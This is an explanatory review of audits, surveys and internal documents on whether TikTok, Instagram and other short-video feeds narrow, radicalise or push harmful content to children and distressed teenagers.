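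One of the users, 35-year-old Amy Russell, credited TikTok's ADHD videos with leading her to a diagnosis that improved her life. Later she could not get them off her feed, and she described the experience as a rabbit hole. About one in 11 of the videos TikTok showed her were about mental health. So a topic can feel inescapable even when it takes up less than a tenth of a feed, and a measure of overall variety could miss the problem.

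### Does a narrower feed become more extreme?

*Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a feed that narrows also leads its user to more extreme material, as many people fear. It used 68 accounts registered to people aged 18 to 24, whereas other audits compare accounts of different ages. The audit covered four contested topics (the flat-earth conspiracy theory, vaccines, climate change and US politics), with cooking as a neutral comparison. TikTok showed the accounts more than 80,000 different videos in September 2025 and January 2026.

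Each account began by searching for a topic and watching 25 videos about it, in most cases from one side of the argument. It then used the For You page for up to about an hour a day, usually for 15 days. A language model classified each video from its description and audio transcript. The account watched, liked and bookmarked every video that matched its topic and side, and all but four of the accounts did the same with every cooking video.

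Half of the 64 accounts that watched cooking started with both cooking and a contested topic. Videos on their two interests soon filled about 70% of their feeds, but almost all of these were about cooking. The other half started with only a contested topic, with eight accounts for each. These are the total numbers of videos on the topic that each group of eight received:

| Starting topic | Videos on that topic |
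|---|---|
| Climate change | 6 |
| Vaccines | 126 |
| Flat earth | 735 |
| US politics | 5,117 |

US politics made up roughly 60–80% of the feed for most of the audit, except during two short periods when TikTok mainly showed other content. Cooking eventually took over the feeds for the remaining topics, a change Pecher and colleagues call a neutralising effect. Accounts that began with anti-vaccine videos received an average of only two videos about vaccines in 15 days.

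This counts against the idea that feeds generally push people to extremes. An account that liked every flat-earth video it saw received more of them at first, but cooking videos outnumbered them after five days. If the ranking model always served stronger versions of whatever a user engaged with, the number of flat-earth videos should have kept growing. In US politics, accounts that started on one side continued to receive mainly that side's videos, with no steady movement in either direction. Four accounts that engaged with both sides received more left-leaning videos, and slightly more as time went on, which Pecher and colleagues say may partly reflect the news at the time.

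The cause of the neutralising effect is less clear. TikTok may remove or limit misinformation, or cooking may be more popular. Popularity cannot be the whole explanation, because hashtags about vaccines and US politics were similarly common, yet the feed treated the two topics very differently. The accounts also liked every cooking video, so the contested topics always had strong competition. The researchers labelled which side a video took but not how extreme it was, so they would have missed a shift towards angrier political videos on the same side.

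Audits of other feeds have found recommendations shifting in different directions. Pecher and colleagues note that early audits of YouTube found chains of recommendations leading to more extreme videos, whereas recent work has found them leading back to mainstream ones. On YouTube Shorts, accounts that started with videos about the South China Sea dispute or Taiwan's presidential election soon received entertainment instead. Some audits of TikTok around the 2024 US election found a push towards right-leaning videos. The direction seems to depend on the topic, the platform and the date.

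Pecher and colleagues' results for these topics may not hold for sad videos. A clip about loneliness usually breaks no rule, so any limits TikTok places on vaccine misinformation would not apply to it. The results therefore give parents some reassurance about conspiracy theories but much less about sadness.

### What real users' histories contain

Real users' feeds are more mixed than most of the bots' feeds. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) analysed the first 1,000 videos in the histories of 220 people, chosen from 347 donors. It counted a video as personalised if it had certain links to the user's past, such as sharing a hashtag with one of the last 50 videos they had liked or watched in full.

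A little over half of the videos met this test. Some would have met it by chance, since unrelated videos can share a hashtag. When the researchers shuffled videos between users, about 20% still qualified. After allowing for these chance matches, they concluded that TikTok was using users' known interests to choose 30% to 50% of the videos.

The average share rose over roughly the first 100 videos, partly because the test needs some history, and then stayed fairly constant. If feeds had kept narrowing, the share would have kept rising. It varied widely between users, however, averaging 74% for the most personalised quarter and 31% for the least personalised quarter. 1,000 videos is also a short period, about three days' viewing for the heavy users in a later study.

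That later study, *Counting How the Seconds Count* (Masood, Kannan and colleagues, 2025), followed 100 donors for much longer. The researchers processed about 2.65 million videos with an AI model that takes in images and sound, and sorted the videos into 100 categories. On a typical day, a user received videos from about 52 categories but spent half of their viewing time on five. By the next day, about four of those five had changed. Over 160 days, a typical user's five most-watched categories took up only about a fifth of their viewing time.

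On this evidence, a feed can be narrow for an evening and broad over several months. That would suit a child whose low mood passes, but it could still give her a very bad evening. Some of the daily change may be noise. The donors saw an average of 332 videos a day, or about six for each category that appeared, so a couple of long videos could push a category into the top five.

The categories limit what the study can show about emotion because many are based on what a video looks like, such as people talking into microphones or talking while they cook. A comedian and someone describing a bereavement could fall into the same category if both held microphones. A feed could therefore become much sadder without becoming less varied by this measure.

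### Why the results are hard to repeat

Mosnar and colleagues spent about nine person-months trying to repeat earlier audits of TikTok, including the one by Vombatkere and colleagues. Some of the earlier audits' code was missing or incomplete, and the papers left out details such as how long a bot should watch a video. TikTok had also changed. About one item in four was now an advertisement and one in 20 a livestream, and the website's code changed several times during the work. TikTok banned five of their bots during the audit and 15 more afterwards.

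In experiments run in early 2025, Mosnar and colleagues found that watching a video had the strongest effect on the feed, whereas earlier researchers had found that following a creator did. Replaying a video also mattered more than earlier work had suggested, and the effect was strongest when a bot played it four times. This is relevant to a girl who replays a clip about a lost friendship, although the bots' chosen topics were things like pets, food and comedy.

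TikTok may have changed its system in the roughly three years between the audits, but differences in method could also explain their conflicting results. In one of the earlier designs, bots watched the videos they were supposed to like for less time than the others. The choice of measure also affected results. When Mosnar and colleagues compared feeds in different countries, location appeared to make an enormous difference under a strict measure of hashtag overlap, but a modest one under a looser measure.

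They also requested their accounts' records from TikTok and found that the viewing histories were almost complete, but most accounts' likes and follows were missing. Likes and follows were also missing for ordinary accounts that used only the website, while actions in the mobile app appeared as expected. The bots run by Baumann and colleagues and by Pecher and colleagues also used the website, so TikTok may have ignored many of their likes. In that case, most of the effects those studies measured would have come from watching and rewatching.

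### How a script differs from a child

Despite these differences, the audits all show that TikTok can detect an interest within the first couple of hundred videos, and that other material still makes up part of the feed, from about a fifth in the most concentrated cases to more than half. They also show that the outcome depends heavily on the topic, so results for gaming or cooking cannot be assumed to apply to sadness.

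The bots' feeds probably narrowed faster than most people's would, because bots behave so consistently. In the illustrative feed of sad clips and football, the child finished only slightly more of the sad clips, so they took 13 rounds to move ahead. If an account finished every sad clip and watched only a tenth of each football clip, the same rule would put sad clips ahead after one round. Baumann and colleagues' bots treated clips even more differently, replaying every matching clip and abandoning everything else almost at once.

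Scripted liking is also unrealistic. Vombatkere and colleagues found that even the most personalised quarter of users liked only 14% of the videos they saw, and the least personalised quarter liked 3%. They concluded that likes are one of the main causes of personalisation, but their test counts links to liked videos as personalisation, so frequent likers would score higher even if likes had no effect on the feed. Masood and colleagues found little sign that likes have an immediate effect. The ten videos after a like resembled the liked video less, on average, than the ten before it.

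The bots could understate a child's experience in other ways. They start with an empty history, while she may have used her account for years. Many judge a video only by its text, so they would skip a wordless clip of someone crying that she would watch three times. She may also send videos to friends or open the app because she can't sleep, and the bots do neither.

Most importantly, a bot's tastes are fixed, so an audit measures only how the feed responds to behaviour. If a run of sad videos changes what a child wants, her feed could narrow much further than any bot's, or much less.

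## What do feeds show to accounts registered as children?

The bots that tested polarising topics on TikTok had accounts registered to young adults. A child's account has a younger stated age, which could change the feed in opposite ways. The platform can use that age to filter out some videos, but also to predict what the child will watch. If many 13-year-olds finish videos of fights and car crashes, a platform that predicts from age would show more of them to other 13-year-olds, even while an age filter removed the worst.

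To measure the overall effect, researchers run sock-puppet audits in which the accounts differ only in age.

### The same scrolling at 13 and 18

Eltaher, Miralles-Pechuán and colleagues (2025), in *Protecting Young Users on Social Media*, compared the videos shown to accounts registered as aged 13 and 18 on YouTube, TikTok and Instagram. Some accounts only scrolled, playing 300 videos for about 20 seconds each without liking, following or rewatching anything. On YouTube and TikTok, others watched 100 videos in the same way, searched for everyday topics, watched another 100, searched for riskier topics and watched a last 100. Instagram accounts only scrolled because searches on its website mostly return profiles. The researchers labelled 3,000 videos by hand.

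The table shows the share they judged harmful on the two platforms where they tested both kinds of behaviour.

| Platform and behaviour | Age 13 | Age 18 |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube, scrolling only | 15% | 8.17% |
| YouTube, with searches | 8% | 8.33% |
| TikTok, scrolling only | 7.83% | 5.67% |
| TikTok, with searches | 7.83% | 4.67% |

Eltaher and colleagues conclude that children's accounts generally receive more harmful videos, and sooner, than adults' accounts. The gap is biggest on YouTube, but it is also least certain there because of how the researchers set up the children's accounts. YouTube asks a parent to set content limits for a child's account, and the researchers chose the loosest setting, so the 15% figure applies to children whose parents have waived most of the protection.

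On YouTube, the child account that searched ended at 8%, level with the adult accounts, which also casts doubt on the age gap. YouTube's rates stayed fairly steady through the three rounds, so this account was apparently well below 15% in the first round, when it had only scrolled. Two accounts with the same age and behaviour may therefore have differed about as much as the 13- and 18-year-old accounts did. On TikTok, the gap between the accounts that only scrolled is six or seven videos in 300, which could easily be chance.

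Eltaher and colleagues defined "harmful" by merging the platforms' own rules into one list, which runs from violence and self-harm to misinformation and spam. They rated most of the harmful videos as low severity, which typically meant jokes or satire on a sensitive subject, such as a stand-up routine about political revolutions. High-severity videos, such as an unironic racist rant, made up less than 1% of the videos shown to the child accounts on each platform. The researchers point out that adults did the rating, and that a video an adult considers mild might badly upset a younger viewer.

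Instagram's results depended on the type of harm. Low-severity hate speech made up 5% of the videos shown to accounts registered as age 13 and 1.33% of those shown to accounts registered as 18. But the younger accounts saw slightly less content in the category that includes accidents, shocking scenes and sexually suggestive clips.

The study also timed how long each account took to reach its first harmful video. For 13-year-olds who only scrolled, this took 3 minutes 6 seconds on YouTube and 3 minutes 49 seconds on TikTok. These times add little information beyond the percentages, because if 7.83% of videos are harmful and each plays for 20 seconds, the first will appear after about 13 videos on average, or a little over four minutes.

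### Why a second audit found less

Xue, Corso and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok*, found hardly any difference between ages. They ran ten accounts registered as aged 13 and ten registered as just over 18 on TikTok's website in Italy for four days, scrolling through 88 videos a day on each. They then used GPT-4o, a language model, to classify each video as harmful or not under TikTok's rules, based on the video's description.

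In most feeds, the model marked fewer than 10% of the videos as harmful. The median was 2.3% for the youth accounts and 3.4% for the adult ones, but two youth accounts had about 14% and 25%. The researchers also searched for words related to harmful topics on one youth account and one adult account. The model marked 27.91% of the youth account's results as harmful and 28.44% of the adult account's.

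The two studies' results differ less than their conclusions do. TikTok is the only platform both covered, and Eltaher and colleagues also found rates below 10% there; their 15% came from YouTube.

Part of the remaining difference probably comes from how the researchers judged the videos. Eltaher and colleagues watched them, so they could catch a cruel joke that a creator spoke aloud. GPT-4o had only the written description, which may not mention the joke. When three Italian speakers checked 100 of the videos, they agreed with only 59% of GPT-4o's harmful labels. GPT-4o also seems to have missed many harmful videos. At the rates it reported, a sample like this one, half of it from searches, should have contained about 16 harmful videos, but the Italian speakers found 41.

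The reviewers also judged 26 of the 50 videos from adult accounts to be harmful, but only 15 of the 50 from youth accounts, a difference the model did not detect. TikTok may therefore have been withholding some material from the youth accounts, although the sample is small and the reviewers agreed only moderately. Xue and colleagues also noticed that TikTok blocked some English search words for youth accounts but allowed the Italian equivalent of one of them.

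The number of accounts in a study matters too. All ten youth accounts in Italy scrolled in the same way, yet videos marked harmful made up 2.3% or less of the feed for half of them and a quarter of the feed for one. A researcher who had opened only that account would have reported a large effect of age. Eltaher and colleagues used very few accounts of each kind, so chance could have skewed their comparison in the same way.

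The audits show that TikTok still recommends harmful material to accounts registered with a child's date of birth. Together, they give no good reason to think that it shows 13-year-olds more of this material than it shows adults.

### What changed the feed on Douyin and Kwai

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild*, studied Douyin and Kwai, two of China's largest short-video apps. They surveyed 683 pupils aged 12 to 17 on paper in class and used the answers to design test accounts that behaved like teenagers. Some accounts started with no history, while others first liked 10 to 20 videos on topics such as campus life and followed 30 to 50 typical creators. The researchers gave the accounts ages of 13, 15 or 17, but had to register the youngest as 14 because of identity checks.

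The accounts received 168,165 recommended videos in July, October and December 2025. A classifier marked 6.11% of them as potentially harmful to teenagers. More than half of these showed minors in a sexualised way, and another 17% showed dangerous stunts. This definition of potentially harmful content is narrower than the one in the European studies because it covers only videos that feature adolescents or are aimed at them.

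The 6.11% is imprecise, because false alarms could account for a good part of it. In testing, the classifier wrongly marked 3.43% of harmless videos. Its false alarm rate must have been lower on real feeds, since it marked less than 3.43% of all videos on some accounts in October.

An account's registered age, gender and location made almost no difference to what its feed showed. The apps treated a 13-year-old's account much like a 17-year-old's, but the main comparison included no adult accounts, so it doesn't show whether the apps ignore age altogether.

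In September 2025 the Chinese government began a crackdown on content harmful to minors. The share of harmful videos fell from 14.64% in July to 2.90% in October on an account with no history, and from 12.92% to 3.14% on one with some likes and follows. Both shares were still below 4% in December. The fall of more than 75% on both accounts suggests that the crackdown had an effect, though something else may have contributed, since there was no comparison app outside the crackdown.

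An account's behaviour could also have a large effect on its feed, in one case larger than that of registered age. In December, that account was used to read the comments under more than 50 harmful videos, without liking or posting anything. Harmful videos made up 4% of its feed in October, 32% on the day the comments were read and 51% the next day, before falling to 12–13% within a week. This was a single account, and the videos presumably had to be opened to reach the comments, so viewing them may have mattered more than reading the comments.

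Both apps also have a Youth Mode, a restricted version that users can switch on. In this mode, the classifier found no harmful videos among 5,863 on Douyin and 2,688 on Kwai. Other protections seem less reliable. *More than half of social media child safety features aren't working* (Duffy, 2026) reports on a test in which most of the safety features tested failed.

However, only 41.5% of the 12- and 13-year-olds surveyed used Youth Mode, falling to 30.6% of 16- and 17-year-olds. Those who didn't use it mostly said they saw no need for it, or found it dull or too restrictive. More than two thirds of each age group said they had seen at least one of the kinds of harmful video the study covered.

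### Advertising that follows a child's interests

Advertising provides clearer evidence that a stated age can change what a platform shows. The European Union's Digital Services Act bans platforms from using profiles of minors to choose which advertisements to show them. The act defines an advertisement as something the platform is paid to promote, so the ban doesn't apply if a cosmetics company pays an influencer to praise a lipstick but nobody pays TikTok to promote the video.

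Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026), in *The DSA's Blind Spot*, created pairs of TikTok accounts to test the ban in Germany in December 2025. In each pair, one account was for a minor aged 16 or 17 and the other for an adult aged 20 or 21 with the same interest. Each account ran for an hour a day over ten days, watching, liking and bookmarking every video that matched its interest. The researchers analysed three pairs, whose interests were beauty, fitness and gaming. They dropped a fourth, on politics, because its videos were hard for both people and software to classify.

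For two of the three interests, minors' accounts received far fewer paid advertisements than adults' accounts. The adult fitness account received 301 and the minor's received none. For gaming, the numbers were 208 and 7. For beauty, the minor's account received more than the adult's, 21 compared with 6, but only one of those 21 was about beauty. On this evidence, TikTok treated the accounts differently because of their age, and Solarova and colleagues conclude that it complied with the ban.

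Most promotions by creators and brands carried no label identifying them as advertising. The minor interested in beauty received 140 unlabelled promotions in ten days, and 129 of them were about beauty. About nine in ten of those shown to the minors interested in fitness and in gaming also matched their interests.

Solarova and colleagues measured this matching by taking the share of an account's promotions that fitted its interest. They then subtracted that topic's share of the promotions shown to accounts of the same age with other interests. The table gives the differences in percentage points.

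| Interest | Adult: paid advertisements | Adult: creator and brand promotions | Minor: creator and brand promotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | 16 | 60 | 86 |
| Fitness | 10 | 67 | 84 |
| Gaming | 14 | 87 | 93 |

Solarova and colleagues report that the profiling of minors was "5-8 times stronger than for adult formal advertising". That figure compares the last column with the first, so the type of advertising differs as well as the age group. For creator and brand promotions, the minors' figures are only 1.1 to 1.4 times as high as the adults'. Each cell contains one account, so even that difference may be due to chance.

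TikTok's ordinary ranking model could produce this match without the company aiming advertising at children. An unlabelled lipstick promotion is also a beauty video, and these accounts liked every beauty video they saw, so the model would be expected to show them more such promotions. It is more certain that the ban covers a small part of the commercial material that reaches a teenager, and that the rest matches her interests about as closely as any other video does.

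If a girl lingers on videos about bad skin because she dislikes her own, the same process could bring her unlabelled promotions for skin creams. The audit didn't test insecurity, but the ban wouldn't prevent this.

### From loneliness to blaming women

The accounts in the tests described so far had either no particular interest or a fairly harmless one. Some researchers instead build an account around a vulnerable young person. *Normalizing toxicity* (2025), a University College London study of misogyny on TikTok, began with interviews of ten people aged 18 to 25 who took part in online misogyny or had seen a lot of it. The researchers used the interviews to create four typical users, including one whose main concern was loneliness.

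The researchers ran a blank account for each user for an hour a day over a week in August and September 2023. A researcher watched in full any video that suited that user, but did not like, comment or search. Over five days, the share of videos that the team classed as misogynistic rose from 13% to 56%. Early videos tended to sympathise with lonely men or offer self-improvement advice, while later ones were more often angry and blamed women. On two of the accounts, openly misogynistic videos later gave way to milder ones about masculinity and "how women think".

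The lonely user's videos started with a feeling he might recognise and moved to an explanation of who was at fault. This differs from a feed filling up with one topic. The pattern fits the idea, seen earlier in simulations, that common videos can lead users to rarer ones.

The team recorded the videos that suited each user, so the 56% appears to be a share of those videos, not of the whole feed. One person chose and coded the videos, colleagues did spot checks, and the team ran no neutral account for comparison. The researchers gave TikTok no identifying information, so the study doesn't show how TikTok treats a user it knows is 13. School leaders told the team they were hearing similar language from pupils, but could not know how much of it came from recommendations.

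### How campaign groups choose their accounts

Campaign groups' tests attract more attention than academic audits, and they usually have the account simulate a problem from the start. For *The Looks Trap*, a late 2026 investigation, the Center for Countering Digital Harm posed as 13-year-old boys on six TikTok accounts in the US, the UK and Ireland. The researchers simulated anxiety about body image by pausing on and liking videos about appearance, fitness and muscle building (Faisal, 2026, *TikTok Pushed Looksmaxxing and Self-Harm Videos*). ("Looksmaxxing" means trying to become as attractive as possible, sometimes by dangerous methods.) Over two hours of scrolling, they collected 6,781 posts.

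*Protect Kids from Online Harm*, a Center for Countering Digital Harm campaign page about the results, reports that one account received harmful content about appearance within eight minutes and another received suicide or self-harm content within five. By the second hour, one in four recommended posts contained material that broke TikTok's rules. After the researchers simulated worsening anxiety, the accounts received 19 times as many recommendations about suicide and self-harm.

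The times are for individual accounts, not averages across the six. The factor of 19 is also hard to interpret without the number of posts, since a rise from one to 19 is very different from a rise from 50 to 950. The one-in-four figure is more informative. It suggests that the safeguards for 13-year-olds can fail often when a boy's account shows a strong interest in his appearance. But the group itself judged which posts broke the rules, and the page that reports the results also asks readers to write to Congress.

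The group, then named the Center for Countering Digital Hate, used a similar method in an earlier test, *Deadly by Design* (2022). It opened accounts registered as 13-year-olds in four countries and paused on videos about body image and mental health. Some of the accounts had usernames that referred to weight loss, according to The Independent's *TikTok’s ‘thermonuclear’ algorithm showed self-harm and eating disorder content to vulnerable users*. A platform can object that accounts set up like this don't behave like typical users.

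That objection is fair if someone presents the results as an ordinary child's feed. It is much weaker as a defence of the feed, because a platform's protections matter most for children who are already anxious about their bodies, and those children may well linger on these videos. The tests can't show whether age made any difference. To find out, the groups would need to run matching adult accounts with the same simulated anxiety.

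*Catching Dark Signals in Algorithms* (2025) analyses videos from a 2023 experiment with 396 profiles on YouTube, Instagram and TikTok. Each profile represented an 8-year-old, a 16-year-old, or a 16-year-old struggling with mental health, and the profiles also varied by gender and race. Because two of these groups are the same age, comparing them separates the effect of signs of distress from the effect of age.

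Viewing habits can make an account look like a child's even without a date of birth. *Empire Amplifier* (Escher, Yrysov and colleagues, 2026), a YouTube audit in Kyrgyzstan, found that simulated children who watched a series of Kyrgyz-language cartoons tended to receive fewer Kyrgyz recommendations than new users did.

Many real children don't have an account with their true age on it. Platforms mostly rely on the age that users enter when they sign up. A ten-year-old who claims to be 13 to join will be 18 in the company's records when she is 15, so any protection that depends on her stated age will end three years early.

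## Do distressed teenagers see more of the content that distresses them?

Scripted accounts have no feelings, so answering this question requires a measure of how real teenagers feel and a record of what the app showed them. Meta has both for Instagram, and its researchers have combined them in at least one study.

### Meta's study of teenagers and body image

During the 2023–24 school year, Meta asked 1,149 teenagers whether and how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram. Its researchers then classified by hand samples of the posts these teenagers saw over three months. Deccan Chronicle's *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens*, a Reuters report from October 2025, describes the findings.

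The researchers counted "eating disorder adjacent" posts, which prominently showed chests, buttocks or thighs, passed judgement on body types, or dealt with disordered eating or poor body image. Instagram does not ban such posts. They made up 10.5% of what the app showed the 223 teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies, compared with 3.3% of what it showed the others.

The unhappier group also saw more posts in broader categories that Meta calls "mature themes", "risky behavior", "harm & cruelty" and "suffering". These posts made up 27% of what they saw, compared with 13.6% for teenagers who had not reported these feelings.

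Meta's researchers wrote that it was "not possible to establish the causal direction of these findings", and that teenagers who felt bad might be seeking the posts out. Because the survey asked how teenagers felt after using Instagram, the comparison group could have included girls who disliked their bodies but saw nothing on the app to remind them of it. The percentages also cover everything the teenagers saw on the platform, so it is hard to separate posts selected by the ranking model from posts by accounts they had chosen to follow.

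Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, called the study proof that the company was committed to understanding young people's experiences and building safer platforms. He said that since July 2025 Instagram had halved the amount of age-restricted content it showed teenagers. Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician at the University of Michigan who reviewed the research for Reuters, found the method robust and the results disturbing. She thought they supported the idea that Instagram profiles vulnerable teenagers and feeds them more harmful content. The study did find that vulnerable teenagers saw more of it, but did not test whether the system had identified them as vulnerable, as "profiling" suggests.

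Another of the study's findings makes deliberate profiling less likely. Meta's screening tools, built to catch posts that break its rules, missed 98.5% of the sensitive content in the study, and the company had only recently started work on an algorithm to detect it. So Instagram was probably matching these posts to these teenagers without any label for the posts, which a model that predicts behaviour can do.

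### Four possible explanations

Teenagers who feel bad about their bodies may seek out the posts that distress them. A girl might search for diet advice, follow fitness accounts or study pictures of people she compares herself with. The app would then be showing her what she looks for, whether or not it is good for her.

The ranking may instead amplify a small signal. She might linger on these posts only slightly longer than other girls do and still receive far more of them. In the invented feed of sad clips and football, a ten-point difference in completion rates gave sad clips 81% of the feed after 20 rounds.

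The posts may also cause the distress. Two girls may feel equally content in September, but if one sees more of these posts, perhaps because she follows more celebrities, she may feel worse than the other by spring.

Finally, a third factor may affect both teenagers' feelings and their feeds. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 teenagers are serious dancers. Half of the dancers often feel bad about their bodies because of remarks in the studio, and body-focused posts make up 12% of all the dancers' feeds because they watch dance. Among the other 800 teenagers, 10% often feel bad about their bodies, and such posts make up 3% of the group's feeds. The teenagers who feel bad are then 100 dancers and 80 others, and body-focused posts make up an average of 8% of their feeds, compared with about 4% for everyone else. They see about twice as much of this content, even though it didn't cause their feelings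 and their feeds didn't respond to those feelings.

More than one explanation can be true of the same girl. She may look up one diet video, be shown twenty, feel worse and look up another. Meta's study cannot rule out any of the four explanations, but it is evidence against the simpler idea that distressed teenagers see the same posts as everyone else and are just more upset by them.

### How little likes explain

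Griffiths, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?*, had better information about what users did. They analysed 1.03 million videos that TikTok delivered over one month to 42 people with eating disorders, about three quarters of whom had anorexia, and 49 people without eating disorders. They looked for videos about appearance, dieting and exercise, and for "toxic" videos that promote eating disorders.

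TikTok showed the people with eating disorders more of all four kinds of video. Griffiths, Hondrogiannis and Brittain (2026) write in *TikTok and Eating Disorders*, a later review of the field, that these users were slightly more likely than the comparison group to engage actively with dieting videos, but much more likely to be shown them. The two groups spent about the same amount of time on TikTok, although those with eating disorders found it much harder to stop.

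Heavier use therefore cannot explain why the patients saw more. Likes cannot explain most of the gap either. If the feed had simply shown people more of what they pressed like on, a large difference in videos seen should have come with a large difference in likes.

The researchers suspect that TikTok was responding to watch time, which would fit with amplification. But seeking is still possible, because someone can look for dieting videos and watch them to the end without liking any. Most people like only a small share of what they watch, so the lack of a like is weak evidence about whether they wanted the video.

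The participants were also mostly adults. *Blurring the Boundaries* (Griffiths, Martyn and colleagues, 2026) describes 42 patients, apparently the same ones, aged 16 to 38 and on average nearly 22. Those with more severe symptoms did not receive detectably more videos promoting eating disorders, but this is weak evidence against a link, because a sample of 42 could reliably reveal only a fairly strong one.

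Studies that follow people over time can show whether the feelings or the videos come first. The 2026 review by Griffiths and colleagues describes two such studies. One followed 252 female undergraduates for nine weeks and found that those with more disordered eating at the start later engaged more with videos about restrictive eating. This suggests that an existing problem can lead people to the content, though the analysis did not separate changes within each student from lasting differences between students. The other surveyed 229 Belgian girls three times over about nine months and found that neither their TikTok use nor their body image predicted later changes in the other. However, it had too few participants to detect modest effects, and it measured how much the girls used TikTok, not what they saw there.

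### Wanting to look and not wanting to

In interviews, it is harder to distinguish content people seek out from content they are shown. Parnell, Hunt and colleagues (2025), in *'Falling down the rabbit hole'*, interviewed 17 women in the UK, aged 18 to 25, who had experienced an eating disorder or disordered eating. Several said they had watched one video that they knew was bad for them and were then shown many more.

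One woman had never searched for this material, but whenever it appeared in her feed she wanted to look at the account that posted it, and she hated herself for doing so. Sometimes she then pressed "Not interested". Parnell and colleagues suggest that the button may have failed because opening the account had already signalled interest. Another woman looked for upsetting pictures. A third said that she sometimes almost wanted to find such content "so that you end up feeling worse", and that she could use the app's controls only when she was in a healthy state of mind. If that is common, the controls work least well for distressed users, who need them most.

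These interviews make it unlikely that deliberate searching explains everything these women saw, but they cannot show how the ranking model used the women's behavior. The researchers recruited through eating disorder charities and analyzed only participants who talked about TikTok's effect on them, so the study also cannot show how common such experiences are. In *TikTok, Body Image Content, and User Wellbeing*, a survey of TikTok users, 51.7% said they did not search for content about body image, diet or fitness but came across it anyway. Some may still have lingered on it, as the interviewed woman who never searched did.

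*Can platform literacy protect vulnerable young people against the risky affordances* (Livingstone, Jessen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar experiences among young people with mental health difficulties. Personalised content could "trigger" their particular vulnerabilities, so they became hypervigilant, compared the risks of different apps and tried to work out how to avoid trouble. When this failed, they tended to blame themselves.

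The same video may also affect a teenager differently from one day to the next. *Algorithmically structured exposure*, which appears to be the full study behind the Bristol interviews, found that adolescents saw good and bad sides to every type of content, including entertainment and news. They associated greater risk with low mood, younger age and knowing less about how feeds work. A distressed teenager may therefore be worse off even when her feed is the same as her friends'.

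### A survey of nearly 2,000 young people

In 2025, the Molly Rose Foundation, a UK suicide prevention charity, surveyed nearly 2,000 young people about their exposure to harmful content, according to The Independent's *Half of girls exposed to harmful content online* (2025). Of the children it classed as having low wellbeing, 68% had seen high-risk content about suicide, self-harm, depression or eating disorders within a week. About half of the girls surveyed had seen such content. More than half of the teenagers surveyed said they had seen potentially high-risk posts in recommended feeds such as TikTok's For You page.

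The charity said algorithms were "targeting those at greatest risk". TikTok replied that the study treated health and wellness content as inherently risky. That objection is relevant to a category as broad as depression, which could include both a doctor's explanation of the symptoms and a post that makes despair look attractive.

The charity's results agree with Meta's finding that unhappy teenagers see more of this material, and the charity has very different interests from Meta's. But the charity relied on what teenagers remembered, while Meta's researchers looked at the posts. A boy who feels low may notice and remember a post about self-harm that his cheerful friend scrolls past, so the survey could show a gap between them even if their feeds were identical.

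The survey is evidence against the idea that teenagers find all of this content by searching. It cannot distinguish between the other explanations, and it provides no evidence that anyone chose to aim posts at unhappy children.

### What TikTok's staff wrote

TikTok's employees ran their own tests, and some of their notes became public by accident. Kentucky, one of more than a dozen states to sue the company, filed its complaint in October 2024 with parts blacked out, but reporters could read the hidden text by copying and pasting it. Louisville Public Media's *AG Coleman sues TikTok* (2024) reported that these passages mainly quoted and summarised internal documents. A judge then sealed the complaint.

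*States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024) quotes a TikTok employee who used a test account to follow several accounts that posted about pain and sadness. The employee wrote that "it took me 20 mins to drop into 'negative' filter bubble". The employee had been in good spirits, but found that so much negative content "makes me lower down mood". Another employee noticed many videos that mentioned suicide. In a 2020 safety presentation, staff warned that the app "can serve potentially harmful content expeditiously".

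The employee was cheerful beforehand and followed the accounts as part of a test, so in this case distress did not lead them to the content. The note therefore supports the idea that such a feed can lower someone's mood, but it describes one adult who was looking for problems and had no comparison feed. Following several sad accounts is also a much stronger signal than replaying a single clip.

Other passages mix TikTok's words with conclusions that the state or journalists drew from them.

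| Subject | TikTok's documents | What others added |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | A "habit moment" comes when a new user has watched 260 videos in the first week | Kentucky: an average user is "likely to become addicted" in under 35 minutes |
| Age | "across most engagement metrics, the younger the user, the better the performance" | NPR: children were the most susceptible to being sucked into the feed |
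| Appearance | The main feed contained a high volume of "not attractive subjects" | Kentucky: by showing fewer of them, TikTok promoted "a narrow beauty norm" |

ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* reports that the 260-video habit figure came from presentations about keeping users. Kentucky reached its 35 minutes by assuming that every video lasts eight seconds (260 × 8 seconds is just under 35 minutes). The 2026 review by Griffiths and colleagues puts the average TikTok video at about 30 seconds, so 260 videos would take 130 minutes, or less than 20 minutes a day over the week. A habit is also not an addiction. The figure is good evidence that TikTok studied how to retain new users, but it doesn't directly show whether sad users get sad videos.

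The line about age comes from a 2019 document and shows that younger users scored higher on most measures of engagement, which could reflect free time and enthusiasm as well as weaker self-control. TikTok's staff did worry about self-control. Another document stated that minors, unlike young adults, "do not have executive function to control their screen time". If that is right, the time a child spends on a video is an especially poor guide to what she wants.

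According to another internal document, TikTok puts users into "filter bubbles" after 30 minutes of continuous use. The company defined a filter bubble as encountering "only" information and opinions that reinforce one's beliefs. Outside audits support the claim about speed more strongly than the claim that users see "only" reinforcing material, because even the bots' most concentrated feeds still included other content.

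TikTok objected that the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes and takes outdated documents out of context". The objection about age is fair, since the documents with known dates come from 2019 to 2021 and the company may have changed its ranking a great deal since then. The objection about context is harder to judge without the full documents. Meta made a similar complaint in 2021 about press coverage of its research on Instagram and teenagers, but it also published two sets of slides with its own notes, which Raychoudhury (2021) announced in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram*.

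### The death of Molly Russell

The Molly Rose Foundation is named after Molly Russell, a British schoolgirl who died in 2017, aged 14. In September 2022, a London coroner concluded that she had died from self-harm while suffering from depression and "the negative effects of online content". He found that this content had contributed to her death in more than a minimal way, and that algorithms had selected some of it without her requesting it.

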